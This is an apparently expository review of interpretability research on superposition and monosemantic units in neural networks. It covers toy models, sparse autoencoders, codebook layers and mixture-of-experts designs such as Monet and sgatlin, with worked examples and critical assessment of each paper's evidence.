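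With two features and one dimension, the weights (1, 0) represent only feature 1, and the weights (0, 1) represent only feature 2. The weights (1, −1) represent both, with h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is, and both outputs are correct. If both are present, each output is off by the smaller of the two strengths. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 give h = 0.5 and outputs of 0.5 and 0, so each output is off by 0.3.

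Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and let features 1 and 2 have importance 1 and I. If the model drops feature 2 and always outputs its average value, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two features share a dimension, with b at zero, the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The table gives both losses when feature 2 is half as important as feature 1.

| How often each feature is present | Drop feature 2 | Share the dimension |
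|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| Half the time | 0.052 | 0.063 |
| One input in ten | 0.015 | 0.0025 |

For rare features, the loss from dropping one falls in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing falls with p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss once features are rare enough, unless one matters far more than the other. The two formulas imply that sharing is best only if the larger importance is at most 2/p − 2.5 times the smaller. This limit is 1.5 when each feature is present in half of inputs, and 17.5 when each is present in one input out of ten. If features are present more than four-sevenths of the time, sharing is never best.

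Elhage and colleagues also trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found the same three outcomes with abrupt transitions between them. The abrupt transitions gave them some hope that superposition might disappear entirely under some conditions instead of only shrinking. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used a similar model with 1,000 features and found that the number of features the network represented also depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the weights during training.

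The list h has no neurons in the strict sense, but in another experiment Elhage and colleagues gave the network 40 ReLU neurons and asked it for the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were frequent, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several. At intermediate levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others, so their strongest activations would come almost entirely from the main feature. The same pattern made SoLU's neurons look cleaner than they were.

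The toy models show that training can produce superposition when the experimenters supply more sparse features than the network has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues assume that text contains features of this kind, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

*Toy Models of Superposition* described three ways to resolve superposition: build models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. Removing it from toy models was easy. A penalty on the sizes of the hidden activations was enough, though it raised the loss. The paper predicted a large increase in loss for language models, which probably rely on a great many rare features. Even a poorly performing model without superposition would be useful for research, because its neurons would provide a list of features to look for in other models. Decomposing an ordinary model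 doesn't harm its performance, but nobody knows how many features to look for, and training no longer helps to keep them apart.

### Same loss, different neurons

Two months later, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reported experiments suggesting that this trade-off might be avoidable. The experiments used 512 synthetic features, each present in about one input in 64, so that an input contained about eight of them. A fixed random matrix compressed the strengths of the 512 features into 64 numbers, from which the network had to recover the original strengths, usually with a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. That layer had more neurons than there were features, so features had to share dimensions only in the input.

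They measured how monosemantic a neuron was by presenting each feature alone at strength 1, then dividing the neuron's activation for its strongest feature by the sum of its activations for all 512 features. A neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature, 0.1 to another and 0 to the rest scores 0.9. They generally called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, which is a much stricter test than asking a person to look at its strongest activations.

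The learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights, had no visible effect on the final loss, but models trained at different rates learned quite different algorithms. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features each had a single monosemantic neuron and another five had two. At low learning rates, many of the neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

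The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias sets a threshold that the input must exceed before the neuron fires, so it filters out weak interference from other features. To encourage such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases at around −1. At that setting no neuron fires, and training can't adjust a ReLU neuron that never fires. They therefore applied a little weight decay to the biases alone, which moved them slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire, and removed the decay for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss as low as before or slightly lower.

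Around 65 polysemantic neurons remained, one more than the number of inputs. Together they compute a linear function that raises each output slightly in proportion to its input. Nobody could assign a feature to any one of these neurons, so even in this nearly ideal network, a list of what each neuron means would leave out the function they compute together.

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons. Adding neurons lowered the loss until there was one for each feature. After that, adding more mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. Networks with negative starting biases did slightly worse than the others just below that point, with 256 to 512 neurons, but better above it. The researchers tentatively think that polysemanticity is how a network compensates for having too few neurons.

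If so, one could add more neurons, but each one requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing some of the connections at random before training. The loss rose so much that an ordinary dense layer did better for the same amount of computation. That doesn't rule out sparse connections in general, since they didn't use training to choose which ones to keep.

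Jermyn had found that making neurons monosemantic did not increase a model's loss. Bricken and colleagues, whose team included Jermyn, report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this result was specific to the task he had chosen.

### The argument against the architectural route

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues explain why they stopped trying to build language models with monosemantic neurons. They had expected such models to perform badly and would have accepted that for the sake of research, but many neurons in their experimental models still responded to several things. Brian Chen, one of the team, had trained these models so that usually only one neuron fired at a time. This prevents superposition, because a feature can't be a pattern across several neurons if only one fires. The paper gives no measurements from these experiments and relies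 mainly on an argument about the loss function.

Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 1.10 if it was one third.

Suppose a text is always in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly there, but in the other three-quarters of cases it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens, so the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model has to split its probability between two tokens in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though superposition is impossible with a single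 on-off neuron.

To see how general this is, it helps to rewrite the loss. With the best possible predictions, it equals the uncertainty about the situation minus the information that the neuron provides:

loss = ln 4 − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Here q is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires, and H(q) is largest when q is one half, whether or not the situations that trigger the neuron have anything in common. Almost any feature of text is present on far fewer than half of all tokens, so a neuron that responds to one such feature can usually provide more information by also responding to another. The result reverses if one situation is common enough. If A accounts for half of all inputs and the other three situations for a sixth each, firing on A alone leaves 0.55 nats of uncertainty about which situation occurred, while firing on A and B leaves 0.61.

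The problem would also remain if the neuron's output were graded instead of limited to on and off. The neuron could then take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the four situations, which would make it even more polysemantic, and with suitable output weights the model could predict every token almost perfectly.

The choice of loss function matters. Under squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, a neuron that fires only on A gives an error of 0 for A and 2/3 otherwise, which averages 0.5. A neuron that fires on A and B gives 0.5 every time, so the two tie. Jermyn's networks, which trained on squared error, also reached equal losses with very different neurons. Bricken and colleagues note this difference between the loss functions and add that language models do not train on squared error.

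The example is less convincing once the number of neurons can change. If the same model has three neurons, at most one of which can fire, they can respond to A, B and C, while none fires for D. The loss is then zero with one meaning per neuron. With six equally common situations and two neurons, the loss is 0.92 if each neuron responds to a single situation, but 0.69 if the six are divided into three pairs. So the pressure towards polysemantic neurons exists when there are more features than units, and goes away when there are enough units. This is a serious objection to redesigning a layer of ordinary width, but a much weaker one to a design with a very large number of units, few of them active at once. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture cannot produce fully monosemantic language models. That follows only if there are more useful features than any practical number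 of units, which the example doesn't show, though it may well be true.

Which features share a neuron can also depend on what they have in common. In the example, A has no more in common with B than with C. If A and B led to some of the same next tokens, grouping them would increase the loss less than grouping A with C, and training would be more likely to produce a neuron for the broader category. A neuron for both French and Spanish is polysemantic to someone who counts them as separate features, but not to someone who counts Romance languages as a feature.

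### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues turned to finding directions in a trained model. Mathematicians had long studied this kind of problem under the name dictionary learning, but the team worried that the stronger methods might recover structure in the activations that the model could not use. They chose a weaker method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which resembles an MLP layer and so should be about as good as the model at separating features.

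An SAE takes an activation vector x from the model, turns it into a longer list f, and uses f to rebuild x as closely as it can:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ), and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is its direction, which always has length 1. Together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

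The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, the sparsity penalty, rewards a copy made from few features at low strengths. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

The earlier example of cat, car and dog shows what the penalty does. Their three directions, 120 degrees apart in a layer of two neurons, add up to zero. The strengths (0, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) therefore produce the same activation vector, so the first term is equal for both. The penalty is λ for (0, 1, 0) and 4λ for (1, 2, 1), so training favours the description that contains only a car.

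The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features. If a feature with true strength s is present alone, and its direction is in the dictionary, the SAE minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and one weaker than 0.1 gets an activation of zero.

Bricken and colleagues note that the cross-entropy argument does not apply to SAEs, because SAEs train on squared error. They had stopped trying to build a wide layer with sparse activations into a language model, and instead used one as a separate network trained only to copy the model's activations.

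### What it found in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of those features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the activations, the model gave lower probabilities to Arabic tokens. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone who examined only neurons would probably have missed the feature. The feature is less specific when it is weakly active. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens at high activations but only 25% at the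 lowest.

To test how typical this was, Jermyn scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the full range of activations, not just the strongest, which corrects the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. The median score out of 14 was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Jermyn was the only rater and co-wrote the paper, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to personal judgment alone. As with the Arabic feature, interpretations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones.

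A readable dictionary might still leave out much of what the layer does. To test this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's copy and measured how much the model's loss rose. With 4,096 features, the increase was 21% of the increase from setting the activations to zero, so by this measure the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into these percentages, since the remainder may consist of a great many rare features.

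Another worry is that an SAE might find patterns in the text that the model never uses. The team's experiments with removing features are good evidence against this, because the SAE is trained only on the activations, not on their effects on the output. The team also shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. It found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could make little sense of the others. They also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

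Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. These SAEs decomposed the residual stream, which has no neurons, so changing an activation function could not have made its coordinates meaningful in this way.

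### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes give different lists of features for the same model. For the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, the encoding that a SoLU neuron had also responded to. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three for base64, and one of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

The splits often follow real differences. Of the three base64 features, one fires mainly on letters and another on digits. The digit feature makes the model less likely to predict another digit next, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognise at first. Similarly, a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing splits into features for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and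 other subjects, each of which predicts different nouns. Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a simple tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model has some ideal set of features, many of them closely related, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. If so, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little damage. They also consider whether some features form continuous families, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

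In the toy models, a feature was an entry in the input, which Elhage and colleagues imagined as a neuron in some larger network. Templeton and colleagues use the word for the units of the SAE's hidden layer. The SAE is in a sense that larger network, but the language model doesn't run on it. A feature's direction lies in the language model's activation space, and removing it can change the model's output, but only the SAE computes how strong the feature is on a given token. The architecture sets the number of neurons in a SoLU layer, regardless of how well anyone can interpret them, whereas the one-layer model has one, three or more base64 features depending on the dictionary size a researcher chose.

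## Codes and experts as the units of a model, 2023 to 2026

Codebook layers and expert layers build a large set of sparsely active units into the language model itself, so the model has to compute with them, whereas a sparse autoencoder stays outside the model it describes. The output of a codebook layer must be a sum of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list. In an expert layer, a router sends each token to only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Bricken and colleagues' argument against monosemantic architectures is weakest for these two designs.

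### How a codebook layer works

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) used vector quantisation to add codebooks to transformers. This old compression technique replaces a vector with the closest entries in a fixed list.

The layer compares an activation vector a with every code cᵢ by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖).

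It keeps the k most similar codes and outputs their sum. The vector a itself goes no further.

Suppose the codebook contains (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the activation a is (3, 1). Its cosine similarities to the codes are 0.95, 0.32 and −0.89, so the output is (2, 0) if k is 1 and (2, 1) if k is 2. The activation (0.3, 0.1), which is a tenth as strong, has the same similarities and gives the same output. Later layers therefore receive no information about how strong the activation was or how closely it matched the codes.

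This is a very tight restriction. A codebook typically had 10,000 codes, so choosing one conveyed 14 bits per token and choosing eight conveyed 91. An ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 16,384 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues placed a separate codebook on the output of each attention head, each MLP layer, or both. The codes replace each output before it is added to the residual stream, which remains an ordinary running sum.

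Choosing codes creates a problem for training, which works by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the loss. A small change in the layer's input, a, usually leaves the same codes chosen, so the output doesn't change and the calculation gives zero. The standard remedy is the straight-through estimator. When the training signal travels backwards through the network, the estimator treats the layer as if it had copied its input, so earlier layers still receive a signal. Training also updates the chosen codes, but not the others.

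The codes also tended to grow during training, because cosine similarity ignores length. Tamkin and colleagues added a second loss term, the squared distance between a and the sum of the chosen codes, which pulls the codes towards the activations but not the reverse. They fine-tuned pretrained models with the codebooks in place, which takes less compute than training from scratch.

### A machine with 100 states

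Tamkin and colleagues checked the codes against a known list of features by training small transformers on the output of a finite state machine. The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and each state has ten randomly chosen successors that are equally likely to come next. The transformers receive only single digits, so the states 18, 00, 39 become 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. They have to infer which state the machine is in and which digits can follow.

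There are 100 states to represent, and 686 possible combinations of a state with the first digit of the next one. The vectors that the codebooks replace have only 128 coordinates, so the network can't give each of these features its own coordinate. The table shows how often models with different codebooks produced a valid move. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Codebooks on | Codes chosen at a time | Valid moves |
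|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 128 | 95.8% |

With codebooks throughout, the model came within a percentage point of the original only when it used 128 codes at once, as many as the vector has coordinates. Tamkin and colleagues analysed the version that uses one code at a time. This version is the easiest to interpret, but it makes an invalid move more than a third of the time.

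In that model, many codes matched the known features closely. For example, one code in the third MLP layer fires on the 0 of state 40. On average, 97.1% of a state's code's firings were on that state. The best single neuron for a state averaged 70.5% when its threshold was set to detect the same share of the state's occurrences.

Replacing the codes also changed the model's predictions as expected. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those for a different state and compared the new prediction with the model's normal prediction for that state. Over 500 random transitions, replacing the codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction most of the way to the normal one, and replacing the codes that combine a state with a digit made the two almost identical. Replacing the codes in a single MLP layer had a much smaller effect. The model therefore stores the current state in several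 layers at once, and no single code is its representation of "state 40".

Codes matched states best in the early layers and less well in later ones. In the last MLP layer, only 247 of the 10,000 codes ever fired on the test sequences. There were nearly 800 situations to tell apart, so many of them shared a code. Tamkin and colleagues found that states with a shared code tend to be followed by similar digits, and they suggest that late layers shift from identifying the state to predicting what comes next.

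Spare units therefore aren't enough to give each unit one meaning. If two states lead to nearly the same prediction, a late layer can give them the same code with little effect on that prediction. The shared code is polysemantic if features are states of the machine, but perhaps not if they are predictions about the next digit.

### Codes in language models

Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a one-layer language model with 21 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. In both cases they mainly studied a version with codebooks only on the attention heads, with eight codes active at a time. The MLP layers, where polysemantic neurons are usually found, had no codebooks and could still write any vector to the residual stream.

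The model's next-token accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% on the children's stories and from 50.5% to 46.7% on Wikipedia. On Wikipedia it did about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, which is about 60% smaller. That is a greater loss than SoLU's without its LayerNorm, though Tamkin and colleagues call it modest. MLP codebooks with 100 codes active at a time reached only 42.5% on Wikipedia. Splitting each MLP output into 16 pieces with 64 codes apiece raised this to 48.5%, but 1,024 codes were then active for a vector of 1,024 coordinates. The larger model also generated text at about half its normal speed, even with a fast search for the closest codes.

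Some of the reported codes fire on months after a preposition or names starting with B, and others on fighting or negative emotions. A code doesn't always fire on the word one would expect. The fighting code might fire on "the" but not on the adjacent "quarrel", possibly because the model stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention.

For a more systematic test, the researchers collected codes that seemed to follow simple rules, such as years beginning with 2, and wrote a text-search pattern for each rule. The codes matched these patterns with over 30% higher precision than the best neurons. However, the researchers chose the rules by looking at the codes, so a neuron with a clear meaning would have scored badly unless some code shared that meaning. They mention a slight bias in favour of the codes, but it could well be larger.

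The interventions are better evidence. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that fired on more than half of the tokens in some passage, kept those that seemed to track a topic, and switched them on while the model was writing. With one football code switched on in each relevant codebook, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5%. When they filled all eight places in the codebook with copies of the same code, the share rose to 95%. The second intervention produces a vector that the layer could never output, because the layer always adds up eight different codes. The test for a mention was also generous. It only searched for certain words, and one story counted as being about fire apparently because a boy "felt like a real fireman".

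Tamkin and colleagues also tried freezing the original model's weights and training only the codebooks to copy its activations, which is close to what a sparse autoencoder does. Accuracy was then 43% on the state machine, compared with 96% when they fine-tuned the whole network, and 28% on Wikipedia, compared with 46%. They didn't tune these comparisons carefully, but gaps this large suggest that the original activations were not already sums of a few on/off codes and that fine-tuning had to rearrange them. They acknowledge that the method interprets "a new network rather than the original one".

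### What an on/off code cannot express

In a codebook model, a feature is by design a vector that a layer either adds or leaves out. Tamkin and colleagues call this view "features-as-points", in contrast to the "features-as-directions" of sparse autoencoders, where each feature also has a strength. They give several reasons to prefer points. A single direction can carry one feature at positive values and another at negative values, or different features at low and high strengths. It may be unclear whether a strength of 0.52 means that the feature is present, that it is fairly weak, or that the model's estimate is uncertain. A small activation may also carry information that researchers overlook, as happened with SoLU.

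A code avoids all of these problems because it is either active or not. Researchers also see exactly what the rest of the network receives, whereas the SoLU ratings used activations from before the LayerNorm.

The disadvantage is that many properties come in degrees. A reviewer, for example, can be mildly pleased or delighted. The network could use a different code for each level, or one code for "pleased" and add a second for "delighted". Tamkin and colleagues suggest both methods, as well as spreading codes over neighbouring tokens, and they take the models' fairly good performance as a sign that such workarounds succeed. But if the second code means "very" only when the first is active, its meaning depends on another code, and describing the codes one at a time is no longer enough to describe the model. With eight active codes out of 10,000, there are about 2^91 possible combinations.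 Tamkin and colleagues think that choosing codes by cosine similarity makes elaborate combinations difficult, but they don't test this.

The fixed k is another problem. The layer outputs eight codes even when two would be enough, and it has to drop one when a token needs nine. A code with a similarity of 0.1 enters the sum at full length, just like one with a similarity of 0.9, so some codes may fire mainly to make up the count.

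Codes are easy to test because each is either on or off, so an unrelated passage can't be dismissed as a weak activation. A code is uninterpretable if no single description fits the passages on which it fires, or if switching it on doesn't change the output as its description predicts. Tamkin and colleagues could find no pattern in the firing of some codes in the state-machine model. In the language models, they tested only codes that already looked promising, so their results don't show how many codes overall would fail.

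### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts models were originally a way to save computation. Expert i is a small MLP with its own weights, Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢ f(Uᵢx). The router has a vector wᵢ for each expert and scores the expert as wᵢ · x. It keeps the k highest scores and uses a softmax to turn them into weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The layer outputs the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by gᵢ. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two are not run. Because only k experts run, a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

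In ordinary models, the experts are too few and too large for each to handle one subject, even though the router switches each one on for only some inputs. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) looked at OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, and found no expert that specialized in any of 14 academic domains. They counted an expert as a specialist if the router was at least twice as likely to choose it for one domain as for any other.

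An expert also contains neurons, which may be interpretable even if the expert as a whole is not. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, built the language model MoE-X on this idea. They observed that wide networks with sparse activations are more likely to capture interpretable factors, but such networks take a great deal of computation to train directly. Experts provide the width with less computation, since eight experts with 4,000 neurons each amount to one layer of 32,000 neurons, most of which the router skips. MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that takes sparsity into account. As in SoLU, a feature is what a neuron responds to, and the test is whether one description fits the neuron at every level of activation.

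*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) provides some evidence that routing helps make neurons interpretable even in models that weren't designed for it. It reports experiments with probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from a limited number of neurons. A probe that used a single neuron was often almost as good as any larger one in mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models. Across twelve models, the advantage grew as the share of experts in use fell. But a successful single-neuron probe shows only that the neuron separates the texts in the test set. It could also respond to something unrelated that the test set doesn't contain.

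### Whether experts escape superposition

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) studies why routing might help. It uses Elhage and colleagues' toy model, in which the features are known in advance, but replaces the single matrix W with several experts. Each expert compresses the list of features into a few numbers and is trained to recover the list from them. A router selects which experts to use.

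Every model had 100 features to represent in 20 dimensions, which were either kept together or divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension and had less superposition. Two features can interfere only if they share an expert, though features within an expert could still overlap. In a smaller experiment with 20 features, a dense model stored ten of them in six dimensions, while a model with three two-dimensional experts stored eight, some of them in superposition.

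Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that experts may make models more interpretable without sacrificing performance. But in their results, the dense model had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The earlier toy models had the same trade-off between loss and superposition. When the researchers matched the number of dimensions active on each input instead of the total, adding experts lowered the loss, but it also gave the models more dimensions to store features in.

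They also describe how routing could in principle remove superposition completely. If no more than m features are ever present at once, one can create an m-dimensional expert for every possible set of m features and send each input to the expert that matches. With 20 features and at most two present, this takes 190 experts. No expert has to store two features in overlapping directions, but each feature, such as "cat", has a separate representation in 19 experts. The number of experts also grows very quickly, reaching about 75 million for 100 features with up to five present.

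Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" in a weaker sense than most work on neurons does. They apply it to any feature whose direction overlaps little with other features' directions, even if that direction is spread over several neurons. Their results are therefore about superposition and don't show that single neurons inside the experts can be interpreted.

Chaudhari and colleagues also redefine specialisation, which researchers have usually studied through load balancing, meaning how evenly the router spreads its inputs. They call an expert specialised if the router sends it the inputs in which a particular feature occurs alone, and if the expert stores that feature with little overlap. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "specialist", and an expert can fail to meet it.

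In 100 models with ten experts each, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, even though each model had 100 features and 100 dimensions in total. The remaining experts stored 706 clean features, or about seven per model. The router tended to send inputs to the experts that stored their features cleanly. When an expert had exactly one clean feature and the input contained only that feature, the router chose that expert 67% of the time, compared with about 10% for an average input. This rose to 100% when the researchers set the router's starting weights so that each expert began with its own features, but 335 experts still had no clean feature.

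These are tiny networks with artificial data, and Chaudhari and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to language models. One difference is that all the experts in a transformer layer write to the same residual stream. Features in different experts can't interfere inside the layer, but they can once the layer has added them to the stream.

### Monet's 262,144 experts

If a few experts must each cover many subjects, an obvious remedy is to use many more experts. The forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* describes the aim as a large pool of small, sparsely active units whose individual contributions to the residual stream people can read. The difficulty is fitting so many experts in memory. In PEER, an earlier design by Xu Owen He, each expert is a single neuron with its own weights. Park and colleagues calculate that a million such experts would need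 4.3 billion parameters in every layer of a model with 2,048 residual channels.

Monet avoids this by assembling its experts from shared parts. In one version, a layer has 512 input matrices Uᵢ and 512 output matrices Vⱼ, and every pair of them forms an expert. Leaving out constant terms,

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ f(Uᵢx).

This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts. In a second version, each expert combines a left half from one list with a right half from another. The router scores the two lists separately, and an expert's weight is the product of the weights of its two parts.

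The experts are therefore far from independent. Suppose the router gives input matrices 1 and 2 a weight of one half each, and does the same for output matrices 1 and 2. Four experts are then active with a weight of one quarter each: (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). If (1, 1) stands for chemical compounds and (2, 2) for US states, the model can't use both without also using the other two, whatever those stand for. Monet reduces the problem by running several routing heads in parallel, which can choose different pairs, and by adding a loss term that pushes each head to concentrate on one part from each list. Even then, 512 experts share each input matrix, so it has to suit all of them.

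Another loss term encourages the router to use all the experts equally often. Some features are much more common than others, so this term could lead the model to split a common feature among several experts and combine rare features in one.

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes on 100 billion tokens, along with dense LLaMA-style models with slightly fewer parameters. The table gives their average accuracy on eight benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

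| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense model | Monet, left and right halves | Monet, input and output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 46.3% |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.3% |

The better version of Monet loses one percentage point or less. With five worked examples in the prompt, the loss rises to 1.7 points at the largest model size. These losses are small compared with those of the codebook models, and they come from training the units together with the model from the start.

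The evidence that single experts have one meaning is much weaker. Park and colleagues show the tokens on which the router gave certain experts the highest scores. One expert fires on the names of US states. Two others respond to "Bay", one in "Bayesian" and the other in the names of geographical areas such as the Bay Area. Park and colleagues present this as a sign that experts recognise context and not just words. But seven of the ten tokens shown for the geographical expert are the word "Water", in names such as the Portland Water Bureau and the South Florida Water Management District. This expert may respond to regional bodies, or it may have two meanings. These examples show selected experts and only their strongest tokens, and the same kind of evidence turned out to be misleading for SoLU.

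The larger experiments remove experts and measure what the model can no longer do. Park and colleagues assigned experts to the 14 academic domains by the same two-to-one rule they had tried on OLMoE, deleted all the experts for one domain, and retested the model on all 14. Accuracy in that domain fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, and no other domain lost more than 2.4. The 1.4-billion-parameter models score only about 35% on this test, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little knowledge to remove, and the smallest drops could be noise.

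Results for programming languages are clearer. After the researchers deleted the Python experts from a version trained on code, the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1. Deleting the 4.1% of experts whose use correlated most with toxic text reduced the probability of toxic output on prompts that tend to provoke it from 93% to 77%, with no loss on the ordinary benchmarks.

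These experiments show that Monet keeps different kinds of knowledge in different experts to a useful degree. They reveal little about single experts, because each deletion removes thousands. Each academic domain accounted for an average of 2.2% of the experts, or about 5,800 per layer. A group that large could be important for biology even if each expert in it also did something unrelated.

A feature in Monet is built as a pair of parts, and Park and colleagues identify it in practice by the tokens for which the router selects that pair. An expert would fail as an interpretable unit if the tokens it receives at low and middling scores didn't fit its label, or if deleting it alone affected something other than what the label describes. Even if an expert passed both tests, it would still be unclear what it computes, because the router's choice shows when the expert is active, while its computation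 depends on matrices it shares with many others.

### Sparsely gated linear neurons

A design from June 2026 reduces experts to the smallest possible size and shares no parts between them. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each MLP layer with a large pool of single neurons and calls the result sgatlin. Neuron i has an input vector uᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. For a residual vector z, a gating network selects eight neurons, gives each a weight gᵢ, and outputs

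Σ gᵢ (uᵢ · z) vᵢ.

The layer does this in several parallel channels and sums the results. In the largest models, it uses less than 0.1% of its parameters on any one token.

These neurons have no activation function, so all the nonlinearity lies in which neurons are used. Once the gating network has chosen them, the layer only multiplies z by a matrix, which one can analyse with ordinary linear algebra. Adding an activation function made the model worse. In a test with 1.2 billion parameters, sgatlin had a perplexity of 18.2 (e to the power of the loss, so lower is better), compared with 20.6 to 21.1 when ReLU, GeLU or a similar function was added.

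Schug also compared sgatlin with two dense layers, an ordinary mixture of experts and PEER, in models of up to 4 billion parameters. With equal computation, sgatlin matched or beat the others at all four budgets. It is the only design here that its author presents as an improvement in efficiency as well as interpretability. The comparisons didn't equalize parameter count or training time, though, and Schug notes that current hardware suits dense layers better. The budgets were also tiny by the standards of commercial models.

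The interpretability study used a much smaller model, with four layers, trained on TinyStories. Schug looked at the whole pattern of gating weights on a token rather than at single neurons. This pattern determines the matrix that the layer applies, and he asked whether similar patterns occur in similar contexts. When he mapped the patterns from 128 stories in two dimensions, those for punctuation marks formed clusters, as did those for the characters' names, with pronouns close by.

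He then took a sentence about a dog named Max and searched for the most similar patterns in other stories. For "Max" these came from other names, and for "dog" some came from mentions of cats, kittens and a bunny. For "wore", even the closest patterns were quite different and came from words with no clear connection to it.

To test whether the patterns affect the output, Schug used simple facts from the stories, such as that the turtle was slow. He gave the model a sentence like "The turtle was" and replaced its gating weights with those from the same sentence about a different noun. This changes which neurons the layer uses and how much weight each gets, without directly changing their input vector. The effects were moderate on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model favors the other noun's adjective as strongly as it would in the other sentence. They were larger when he swapped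 the weights at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it processes the noun.

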